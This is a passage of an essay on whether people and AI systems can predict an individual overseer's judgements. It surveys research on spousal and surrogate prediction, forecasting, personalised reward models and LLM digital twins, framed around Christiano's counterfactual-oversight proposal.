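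Personality traits are at the other extreme, because they change slowly. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared people's judgements of personality with a computer's. Volunteers on Facebook filled in a 100-item questionnaire about themselves, and the computer predicted their scores on five broad traits, such as openness and extraversion, from the pages they had "Liked". Friends and relatives judged the same traits. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own ratings, while their Facebook friends' judgements correlated at 0.49. Chance would give zero.

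According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed ten Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227. The human judges may have been at a disadvantage because they used a cruder instrument, a questionnaire with only ten items.

This comparison is of traits, and an overseer's traits don't determine her judgements. Two people who are equally open, conscientious and agreeable can disagree about whether to switch off a ventilator. But the comparison does show that a machine can combine many weak clues to describe tens of thousands of strangers, more than any human judge could attempt, about as well as people close to them do.

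### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

In the experiments on couples and patients, people mostly predicted quick answers. In the experiment in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters tried to predict what one person would conclude after investigating a question, which is closer to the predictor's task. One aim of the experiment was to get evidence on claims behind iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for extending human oversight with the help of AI assistants.

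The person was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who does generalist research. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes this as judging and combining claims from many fields without specialist knowledge. She had published many checks of claims in books, so forecasters could study how she worked. For the experiment she chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did.

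1. Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and estimated how likely she would think it after ten more hours of research. She gave a probability distribution over the range from 0% to 100%, instead of a single number.
2. Nineteen forecasters, some of them highly skilled, predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research. They also posted their sources and reasoning. Their pay depended on how much they improved on the group's average forecast.
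3. A random number generator picked eight of the ten claims, and Van Nostrand spent six hours researching them. The forecasters didn't know in advance which claims it would pick, so they had a reason to take all ten seriously.
4. She gave her answers, then saw the forecasts and had the chance to change her mind. She didn't change any.

This is a small counterfactual loop in which the overseer answers 80% of the questions instead of 0.001%.

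The forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a probability of 70% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored around −4, which is like giving 5% to something that then happens. By this measure, the forecasters predicted her conclusions much better than she had herself.

However, a logarithmic score heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the researchers suggest that the forecasters may have helped mostly by adding uncertainty. A simple baseline forecast, spread evenly from 0% to 100%, might also have beaten Van Nostrand's early estimates. The forecasters also had some influence on the answers, because she read their sources and arguments before reaching her conclusions, although the organisers had removed probabilities and general opinions. If the forecasters had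 found the same misleading source, she might have made the same mistake as them.

A second group of forecasters, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, scored about −4. They didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting, which may have lowered their score. But they also put in less effort and used simpler forecasts, so the comparison can't show how much knowing Van Nostrand's work helped. With only eight claims, the two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the experiment.

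Van Nostrand later spent three more hours on each of two claims. For the other six, she reread her notes a week later and gave new answers. The researchers found her highly consistent, but this is weak evidence that she agrees with herself, because answers given after rereading notes aren't fresh judgements.

The forecasts also cost 20% more per question than asking her directly, not counting the organisers' time. That cost might be easy to reduce, because most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each question. The first forecaster was often one of the best, and later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it.

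The biggest difference from an overseer's task is that these claims were about history, so a forecaster could ignore Van Nostrand's personality, research a claim and expect her to find the same evidence. This approach works much less well when two people agree on the facts but disagree about what matters. The experiment gives encouraging evidence that forecasters can predict what a careful person's research will conclude, but little evidence about whether they can predict her values.

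### Projection, stereotypes and overconfidence

People often assume that others share their views. This *projection* causes errors, but one's own view can also be the best guess available. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other better by simply giving their own answers. In the 2018 experiment, however, couples without special instructions predicted better than they would have by giving their own answers. Their predictions missed by 1.46 points on average, with a correlation of 0.50, while their own answers would have missed by 1.77 points, with a correlation of 0.31. They therefore knew something about their partners beyond what the two had in common.

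Stereotypes are similar, because a belief about a group can be accurate on average, as many beliefs about old people seem to be. Someone who stops using such a belief needs better information to replace it. The rule about life-saving treatment is in effect a stereotype of the American public, and it predicted patients' wishes as well as relatives did. It fails for patients who want something unusual, but relatives seem to be wrong about many of these patients too.

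Perspective taking can make people project less, but it gives them no new facts about the other person, which may be why it is so disappointing.

Overconfidence makes the errors harder to catch. In the experiment with 104 couples, predictors thought they had got 13.71 of the 20 answers exactly right, but they had got 6.20. Those who had asked about the statements were far more accurate than the rest but not much more confident. Familiarity may also make people's confidence less reliable. In an earlier experiment with 21 statements, partners got about one more right than strangers did, but believed they had got five more right.

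This is a problem for deferral, which depends on noticing when a prediction is doubtful. Across the 104 couples, people who thought they had more answers right were barely more accurate than the others (a correlation of 0.15, which could easily be chance). But this correlation compares different people, and a wife who overestimates her total score may still know which of her guesses are doubtful.

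### Which standards people meet

By definition, people meet the acquaintance standard for the few people they know well. The standard is fairly low for treatment wishes, where a crude rule can match it. But nobody can meet it right away for just any overseer. Strangers' predictions of people's opinions were close to chance, and even a very perceptive person would need time to get to know each new overseer.

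The repeat standard is harder to assess, because a fair test would ask the same people the same questions twice and have someone else predict their answers. As a very rough comparison, participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's research gave exactly the same rating to 51% of moral dilemmas a week later. Partners in the 2018 experiment predicted about 25% of answers exactly without asking, and 43% just after asking about all of them. Both studies used seven-point scales. Opinions about holidays and policing may be more or less stable than those about moral dilemmas, but the gap between 25% and 51% is large enough that couples who haven't just asked probably fall short of the repeat standard.

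People fall far short of the coverage standard on questions like the medical ones. Surrogates predicted wrongly about a third of the time on choices that mostly concerned life-saving treatment, and in the stroke scenarios they missed nearly all the patients with unusual wishes.

Christiano could fairly reply that researchers choose questions on which people differ. They don't ask a husband whether his wife would object to a surgeon operating without anaesthetic to save money, because even a stranger could answer correctly. If all grave errors are as easy to recognise as this, people may already be nearly good enough at predicting the judgements of almost any overseer. But grave errors may also include keeping a patient on a ventilator for years against her wishes, and even the people who know her best are often wrong about what she would want.

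## From observations and past answers to a prediction

In the experiment with 104 couples, people who asked their partner for some opinions predicted much better, but only on the statements they had asked about. An AI predictor has the same problem on a far larger scale, because an overseer who answers 100 questions may leave millions of others unanswered. To predict her answers to those, it can use what else it has observed about her and what it knows about other people.

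### Direct and indirect evidence

A past response is a direct example of what the predictor must produce. If the overseer rejected a plan to stack crates of glasses six high on Monday, she will probably reject the same plan on Tuesday. Her answer is less helpful for predicting how she would judge a plan to send the glasses by a cheaper carrier. Sense data covers many more situations, but most of it doesn't come as a question with an answer, so the predictor has to work out what it implies about her judgements.

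In Christiano's example of the remark "Please be careful with those boxes", the predictor first infers that the overseer wants the boxes intact, then uses this to predict that she will object to a plan to drop them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model for the first step an inverse model, because it infers people's beliefs and goals from what they do. A forward model uses beliefs and goals to predict what people will do.

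A made-up example shows how much a predictor can learn from one remark. Suppose 700 people in 1,000 would object to a plan that might drop the boxes, and 30% of those 700 would ask for care on a given afternoon. Of the 300 who wouldn't object, 3% would also ask for care, out of politeness. Then 219 people would ask for care, and 210 of them would object to the plan. If the overseer asks for care, the predictor should therefore raise the probability that she would object from 70% to 96%, without having asked her anything. If she says nothing, the probability falls only to 63%, because most people who would object don't ask for care.

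The calculation depends on the 30% and the 3%, which are assumptions about how people talk. If the overseer says "be careful" whenever anyone lifts anything, the remark is not evidence about these boxes. (A later section covers the limits of inferring values from behaviour.) In the Arbital essay on the counterfactual loop, Christiano therefore requires "some contact or common understanding" between the overseer and the machines. Weak systems depend more on her direct answers, but he suggests that many similar systems could share these, so she would need to give very few per system.

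A predictor can combine both kinds of evidence in one calculation. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes this for a robot arm that learns a task from a person. Let θ stand for what the person wants, D for her demonstrations of the task, C for the times she corrected the robot, and Q for her stated preferences. Then

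P(θ | D, C, Q) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ) × P(C | θ) × P(Q | θ)

The first factor on the right is how likely each θ was before the robot observed her. Each of the others is the probability of one part of her observed behaviour if she wanted θ. The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an overseer, one factor would come from past responses and another from the remark about the boxes.

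Multiplying the factors like this assumes they are independent once θ is known. If the overseer sends the same complaint to three colleagues, a system that counts it three times will be too confident.

### Starting from what people in general would say

The simplest way to use other people's answers is to treat them as if the overseer had already given a few of them herself. Suppose most people approve of a certain kind of purchase about 70% of the time. The predictor can start a new overseer with ten imaginary answers, seven approvals and three disapprovals. This starting point is called the *prior*. If she then gives n real answers, k of them approvals, the predicted chance that she approves next time is

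(7 + k) / (10 + n)

With one approval in five answers, the prediction is 8/15, or 53%. Her own approval rate is only 20%, but five answers are weak evidence that she differs from other people. With four approvals in 20 answers, her own rate is still 20%, but the prediction falls to 11/30, or 37%. The imaginary answers make up two thirds of the total in the first case and one third in the second, and after 1,000 real answers they would hardly affect the prediction.

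The right number of imaginary answers depends on how much people differ. Ten is about right if individual approval rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points around the average of 70%. If people are more alike, with a standard deviation between 4 and 5 points, the prior should count for about 100 answers. Four approvals in 20 would then lower the prediction only from 70% to 62%. Builders can use other people's records to estimate how much people differ before the new overseer has answered anything.

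Prior assumptions matter most when data is scarce. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how often people would choose one gamble over another. Entrants could learn from the results for 90 pairs of gambles, and models by psychologists and economists mostly beat standard machine learning. In later research with more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat all existing psychological theories. A mixture of those theories could match the network, and it reached high accuracy with much less data. A set of 100 answers from an overseer is much closer in size to the competition's data than to the later research's.

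Counting approvals also requires deciding which questions are of the same kind. An overseer may have rejected four purchases from one supplier because they were expensive, or because she distrusted the supplier. The count is the same either way, but her reason could affect whether she would approve a cheap purchase from that supplier.

### Eighteen weights from eight answers

A *hierarchical* model solves part of this problem by describing each question in terms of features and estimating how much each person cares about each feature. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) builds one for the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. In each, they decide whether the car should swerve or stay on course, and so who dies.

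The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people it saves are old, female or doctors. Each visitor has a weight for every feature, and the value u of an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying, then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−U)

Suppose someone's weights come to 1.5 for each child saved and 0.5 for each elderly person. Swerving would save one child, and staying would save two elderly people. U is then 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so she swerves with probability 62%.

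Kim and colleagues used only eight answers from each person to estimate the weights. Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 numbers by themselves, so the model assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution for her group:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w_i is the list of person i's weights and w^g is the group's average, which corresponds to the 70% in the purchasing example. Σ^g describes how much people's weights on each feature differ and which weights tend to go together. If people in the group who care more about infants also care more about pregnant women, a person's answer about infants changes the prediction about pregnant women, even if that person was never asked about pregnant women.

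The researchers tested the model by predicting each person's remaining five answers, using samples of four to 128 people. Its predictions improved as the sample grew. They were also better than those of two other models, one that gave everyone the same weights and one that learned about each person separately. The second of these didn't improve with more people, because it couldn't use what it learned about one person to predict another's answers.

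This is an easy case of predicting an overseer's judgements, because all 13 answers came from the same kind of question. The researchers also chose the 18 features by hand, and these may leave out some of a person's reasons, such as the belief that passengers accepted the risk by getting into the car. Ho and Griffiths describe a partial remedy by Agrawal and colleagues, who trained a more flexible model on over ten million Moral Machine decisions and used its predictions to find features that a simpler model was missing.

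Kim and colleagues also found useful sense data in people's response times. Among 1,727 American visitors, people tended to answer more slowly when the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. A quick answer may therefore mean that the person strongly prefers one option. The researchers planned to use response times to learn people's weights faster, but hadn't yet done so.

### Reward models for one person

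Hand-picked features are impractical when the questions can be about anything. Developers of language models have a similar problem when they train a *reward model*, which scores the model's replies by how much people would like them. They usually ask people which of two replies is better and fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. This has the same form as the equation for swerving. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices and gives a reply one score for all users. A personalised one gives different users different scores.

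*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) summarises each person in a short list of numbers, z. The score r(s, z) depends on both the reply s and the person's z. A network called an encoder uses a few of the person's comparisons to estimate z and how uncertain that estimate is. Training rewards accurate predictions of people's choices and penalises moving z away from a general prior. This penalty has much the same effect as the ten imaginary answers. The encoder needs no further training for a new user, who answers between two and eight questions from a fixed survey.

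The method predicted about 75% of choices correctly in a test with two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. A pooled model was right 50% of the time, as expected, because the researchers had removed the cases where the users agreed. With four simulated users, the method scored 61% and the pooled model 53%. The method still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers the method used to estimate z. With that much noise, two answers to the same question would disagree 37.5% of the time.

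Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a formula closer to the Moral Machine model:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, the φs are features that everyone shares, and the ws are the weights for person h. The system learns the features from many people's comparisons rather than having researchers choose them. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only her weights, which is a simple statistical problem. The experiments used 10 to 50 comparisons from each new user. With 10, the model predicted about 70% of simulated users' choices.

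The system has to learn the features from data that shows which answers came from the same person. When the researchers took features from a pooled model and fitted weights to a new user's ten answers, the result was no better than the pooled model. They also derived a bound on the error that can fall to zero with answers from more people, but not with more answers from the same people. To predict one overseer well, builders may therefore need to collect answers from many other people first.

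Two variations change how the system finds a new person's weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes LoRe, in which each person's score is a weighted average of K shared scores. The weights can't be negative, so LoRe can't represent someone who dislikes exactly what all the shared scores reward. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, start everyone at the same weights, w_0, and adjust them slightly to fit the new person's answers:

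w_u = w_0 − α∇L(w_0)

L measures how badly the weights predict her answers, ∇L is the direction in which L grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The system learns starting weights w_0 from which one small step works well for most people. This again limits how far a few answers can move the prediction.

### Results with real people

Simulated users may have preferences that are unusually consistent or unusually different from one another. Cai and colleagues tested their method on real people's choices between chatbot replies, from the PRISM dataset, and between summaries of Reddit posts. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, similarly tested a new method on choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The table gives results for people whose choices the researchers did not use in the main training.

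| Choices | Answers from each new person | Pooled model | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about three conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12 comparisons | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The gains from personalisation are small. On PRISM, most of the other personalised methods did no better than the pooled model. The gains also depend on how good the pooled model is. Xu and colleagues tested Cai's method on the Reddit summaries and got nearly the same accuracy as Cai had, 69.8%, but their pooled model scored only 64.3%. Personalisation therefore seemed to add more than five points in Xu's paper and less than two in Cai's.

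Cai and colleagues were concerned about the people whom the models predicted worst. On PRISM, average accuracy for the worst tenth was about 38% even with their own method, which is worse than chance. Luck could explain much of this result, which would otherwise be worrying for a predictor that should work for any overseer. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. Researchers would need many more answers per person to find out who is really hard to predict.

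It would also help to know how often these people repeat their own choices. An accuracy of 65% could be close to the limit if they choose almost at random between similar replies, or far below it if they choose consistently.

More data from one person helps less than one might expect. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 research ideas from −2 to 2. The team trained a separate model on 1,600 of each person's ratings, then tested whether it could predict which of two remaining ideas that person had rated higher. The models were right about 77% of the time for one researcher and 80% for the other. When the team swapped the models, so that each predicted the other researcher's ratings, both were right about 75% of the time.

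So training on 1,600 of a person's own ratings added only two and five points to what a model could learn from someone else's. Most of what the models learned was apparently common to both researchers. The choice of rater mattered more, since models trained on ratings by AI systems got between 46% and 67% of the same pairs right. At three hours per considered judgement, an overseer would need more than two working years to make 1,600 of them.

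### Ranking and rating

Another drawback of comparisons for an overseer's predictor is that they show which option is better without showing whether either is acceptable. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a model scores two replies to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two replies to another prompt at 1 and 0. The model has ranked both pairs correctly, but it scores the worse reply to the first prompt far above the better reply to the second. The comparisons can't be used to check whether that is right, because adding 100 to both scores in a pair doesn't change the prediction of which reply the person prefers.

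Arthur can choose between actions by ranking them. To decide whether to ask Hugh or refuse to act, he also needs to know how good the best action is.

Xu and colleagues pull the average score of each pair towards zero, so both pairs in the example become 0.5 and −0.5. They then use each person's answers to convert scores into probabilities that she would prefer a reply. This lets the system predict her reaction to replies she has never rated and train on its most confident predictions. They got their Chatbot Arena result this way.

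Centring the scores could be dangerous for an overseer because it treats every pair as equally good on average. If she compares two reckless plans, the slightly less reckless one gets a positive score. Builders could avoid this by sometimes asking her to rate a single plan, as Gu and colleagues did with research ideas, or to say whether she would allow it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning a language model

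Language models can predict an overseer's answers without a list of features or a special network for each person. In *prompting*, the system gives the model a text about the overseer, such as an interview transcript or a list of her past answers, and asks it to answer a new question as she would. In *fine-tuning*, the builders train the model further on her record, which changes the model itself. Gu and colleagues' reward models are an example of fine-tuning.

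The language model's earlier training takes the place of the prior, because the model has read an enormous amount about what people want and how they justify it. A prompt can also mix past responses with sense data. An interview in which the overseer mentions that her father died in a factory accident might help to predict her answers about safety at work, although no question in her record concerns it. (The next section covers how accurate such interview-based predictions are.)

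Prompting takes effect immediately, so the system can add a new answer to the prompt and use it for the next prediction. But the builders can't easily control how much the model weighs the answers against what it learned in training, and the balance may change from one question to the next. In the purchasing example, someone sets that balance directly by deciding that the prior counts as much as ten answers.

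Barreto and colleagues gave ten of a simulated user's choices to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models from 2024, and asked them to predict another. Both did no better than chance. The task was unusual because the simulated users liked or disliked things such as long replies and adverbs. Real people tend to want a good answer to their question, so the language models' knowledge of real people may have hindered them. The team's own model had learned from other simulated users, so it started with a more suitable prior. Newer language models might do better.

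The difference between prompting and fine-tuning was small on real people's choices. Cai and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, a method that writes a description of a person from her earlier choices and puts it in the prompt. With a small language model, it correctly predicted 63.4% of new people's choices on PRISM. A fine-tuned version scored 64.5%, about the same as the pooled model's 64.2%.

A predictor may sometimes need no past responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a system that chooses between possible texts using only a profile of the person, such as her past reviews. On three datasets, it matched Poddar's method within the margin of error, even though that method had examples of each person's preferences. However, the scores measured how far the chosen texts' wording overlapped with a reference text, and a predictor can imitate an overseer's style quite well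 without being able to predict what she would approve.

Fine-tuning can use a record too long to fit in a prompt, but it usually needs more examples and takes longer to update. If the overseer changes her mind, the builders have to train the model again, whereas with prompting they can delete the old answer. A sensible compromise might be to fine-tune on many people's records and put the individual overseer's answers in the prompt. Poddar and colleagues do something similar with their encoder.

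### Choosing what to ask

If an overseer can answer only a few questions, the choice of questions matters a lot. Poddar and colleagues choose the questions with the highest *information gain*, meaning those whose answers should reduce uncertainty about z the most on average.

Suppose an overseer is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and the predictor knows how often each type would approve each of four plans. Determining which type she is takes one bit of information.

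| Plan | Cautious type approves | Bold type approves | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Book one of two very similar hotels | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Try a new supplier for a small order | 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Skip a safety check to meet a deadline | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The overseer's choice of hotel is as uncertain as it can be, but asking about it would reveal nothing about her type, because both types choose at random. Asking whether she approves of skipping the safety check is much more useful. If she does, the probability that she is bold rises from 50% to 90%, which helps predict her answers to many other questions.

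In simulated control tasks, such as steering to a person's preferred place in a maze, Poddar and colleagues got the same performance with half as many questions. They suggested that the method could also work for language models.

Asking about the reasons for a choice is another way to learn more from each question. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people which features they prefer as well as which option. An overseer who rejects a supplier could also say whether she prefers its prices and its safety record to a competitor's, which would help separate the two explanations for her rejected purchases. This doesn't always work, since someone can prefer footballs to basketballs without caring about size or bounciness in general. The reasons people give can also be unreliable, as the survey with the reversed answers showed.

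A system that looks for the most informative questions will probably pick unusually difficult ones, so its accuracy on them may not reflect its average accuracy. Builders should therefore estimate average accuracy using only the questions that the coin in the counterfactual loop selects at random, and keep those questions separate from the rest.

Information gain also doesn't account for the stakes. A question about prose style might reveal more about z than a question about a rare but disastrous plan, even if the question about the plan is more important to ask. Builders could give more weight to questions where a wrong prediction would do great harm. The coin will probably miss such questions if they are rare, but a system that looked for them, or made up similar ones in advance, could ask the overseer about them before it had to act, though it would still miss any it didn't recognise as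 dangerous.

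## How accurately language models predict individual people

Several research teams have given language models detailed records of real people and tested how well the models predict those people's answers to new questions. In some tests, the models were at least 85% as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. But a model can reach most of that accuracy by predicting how people in general would answer. An overseer needs a predictor that also predicts when her answers would differ from most people's.

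### Averages, answers and differences

Suppose three people rate a plan 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A predictor may get their average rating right, come close to each person's rating, or correctly tell who likes the plan more. Doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the others:

| Predicted ratings | Average | Closeness to each person | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
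| 4, 4, 4 | Right | 78% | Missed entirely |
| 3, 5, 7 | One point too high | 83% | Exactly right |
| 6, 4, 2 | Right | 56% | Reversed |

Closeness here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range, which is six points. Many studies call this accuracy, but it gives partial credit for near misses, so a predictor that answers 4 for everyone scores 78% without using any information about individuals.

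A system that acts on a prediction of an overseer's answer needs that particular prediction to be right. Differences between people show whether the predictor has learned anything about her or is only reproducing public opinion.

### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 US adults. The study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the researchers have since repeated it with newer models. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five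 experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To predict someone's answers, the researchers put her record in the prompt and told the model to imitate her. The prompt never included her answers to the questions the model had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped too much with the interview, which left 150. The table gives the share of answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) matched exactly, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

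| What the model knew about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| A short description she wrote of herself | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Her interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Her interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

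Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 35% of the time, and always giving the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. Dividing 59.3% by the participants' own consistency gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.75, so a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. With only the interview, GPT-4o closed less than a third of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%. With the interview and survey answers together, Claude closed two thirds of it, so it was using information specific to each person.

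Some of this knowledge comes from people more or less giving the answer in the interview. Someone who mentions being on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues checked 200 transcripts and found that the interview stated the answer to about 10% of the questions and stated or implied it for 41%. For social and moral attitudes, the questions closest to an overseer's judgements, the figures were only 1% and 24%. On those questions, Claude matched 61% of answers from demographics alone, 65% from the interview, and 69% when it had both the interview and the survey answers. Participants repeated 79% of their own answers.

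The interviews did not help the model predict what people did with real money. In games where participants could share money, trust a stranger with it or contribute to a common pot, the simulations were off by between 27% and 29% of the scale on average. Predictions that gave everyone the average choice were off by 28%, and participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 21%. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play such a game, and even a detailed life story rarely gave the model enough to work it out.

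Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind. They have published their code, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't easily check the predictions based on interviews.

### Twins built from 500 answers

A language model that imitates a particular person from her record is often called a *digital twin*. The standard dataset for building twins is a public one from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Olivier Toubia and colleagues. It covers 2,058 US adults who answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers withheld 88 questions from 17 tasks, including famous experiments on biases in judgement, and had GPT-4.1-mini (2025) predict the answers. The twins' closeness was about 72%, and their normalised accuracy was about 0.88.

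Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed this test and added a predictor that used no information about the individual. For each question, it gave the average answer of the other participants. Its closeness was 75.6%, compared with 72.7% for the twins and 81.6% for the participants' own repeated answers. Its normalised accuracy was therefore 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the twins.

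The twins score lower on exact matches than on closeness. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that gpt-5.4-nano, a newer but small model, exactly matched 57% of the withheld answers in one wave of the survey and 56% in the other when it had the whole record.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave the twins a harder test. 1,784 people from the same dataset took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) predicted each person's answers.

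| What the model knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| (Random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Over 500 of her answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The last column is high only if people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who also gave higher answers. With the full record instead of 14 facts, the model was somewhat better at telling people apart, but its closeness was barely higher, and that difference in closeness could easily be chance. Always choosing the middle of the scale would give a closeness of 75% if people's answers were spread evenly over it. Nobody answered these questions twice, so there is no normalised accuracy for this test.

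Peng and colleagues concluded that the twins stay too close to what the model would say anyway. On average, a twin's answer differed from the real person's answer by 25% of the scale, but differed by only 17.5% from the answer of a model given no information about that person. In the previous section's purchasing example, this would mean treating the prior as worth too many imaginary answers. Changing the model didn't solve this. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, whose best version had a closeness of 75.2% and a correlation of 0.23.

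Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, the best-known model trained specifically on human behaviour, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT. They thought the cause might be the Llama model underneath Centaur, the way they formatted the questions, or how unfamiliar the questions were, so the result is weak evidence about models of this type in general. But training on large numbers of people who each took part in one experiment may also teach a model how people typically behave without teaching it how one person's answers relate to each other.

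Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the original test with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Closeness ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so none clearly improved on the original twins. The correlation across people was below 0.30 for most tasks, and for about half it was within the range expected from random answers. The correlations were medium to large when the researchers compared each person's answers to several questions with her twin's, but such correlations can be high simply because some questions get higher answers from everyone, twins included.

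The same thing happens with personality. Claude used the interviews in Park's study to predict each person's five personality traits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the person's traits when the researchers compared the traits within each person, and 0.56 when they compared people on each trait.

The models also made people seem more alike, and more logical, than they are. In one of the tasks Zhang and Ma used, people decide whether to accept a vaccine that carries its own risk. About 45% of people usually refuse, but in five of the six models only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused. If 45% of these participants refused too, even the best of the five models wrongly predicted that at least 79% of the refusers would accept. Relatives predicting patients' wishes in the stroke scenarios made a similar mistake and missed nearly everyone who wanted something unusual.

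### Accurate about the public, inaccurate about the person

Ahn and colleagues used the answers from Peng's 19 studies to measure how well GPT-4.1 could predict the views of the public and those of each person. They kept 133 questions with ordered scales, answered by 1,728 people.

- The model's average prediction for a question had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average answer. It therefore accounted for about 60% of the variation in averages from one question to another.
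- Its closeness to individual answers was 75.8%, slightly worse than the 76.9% for predicting the average answer every time.
- After the researchers subtracted each question's average, the model's predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the variation in how people differed from that average.

When the researchers randomly swapped predictions between people, the 4.4% fell to almost zero, so it wasn't luck. The model was using the records, but only a little.

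Noise in people's answers only partly explains why the model predicts their differences poorly. Ahn and colleagues measured this noise using the original dataset, in which participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable, so a predictor could in principle account for that much. The twins accounted for 5.3%, about a twelfth of that.

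Most of the stable variation, 55 of the 61 percentage points, was specific to the question, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The other 6 points came from some people giving high ratings to nearly everything, a habit a model can learn from almost any record of their answers. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

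In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average was more accurate than using the models, by between one and three points. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting personality questionnaire results from people's writing. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to what one would expect of people in general, although GPT-4 did better on some traits.

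The comparison with the average is slightly unfair to the models, because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, and nobody may have answered an overseer's question before. In that case, a model that can estimate what most people would say is useful and may avoid many gross errors, though it doesn't model the overseer as an individual.

### When the record is relevant

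Park's results are much better than Peng's. Given interviews and survey answers, Claude beat the most common answer by 13 points, while the twins in the 19 new studies didn't beat the average. Newer models explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1 and still beat the most common answer by nine points when given the same interviews and survey answers.

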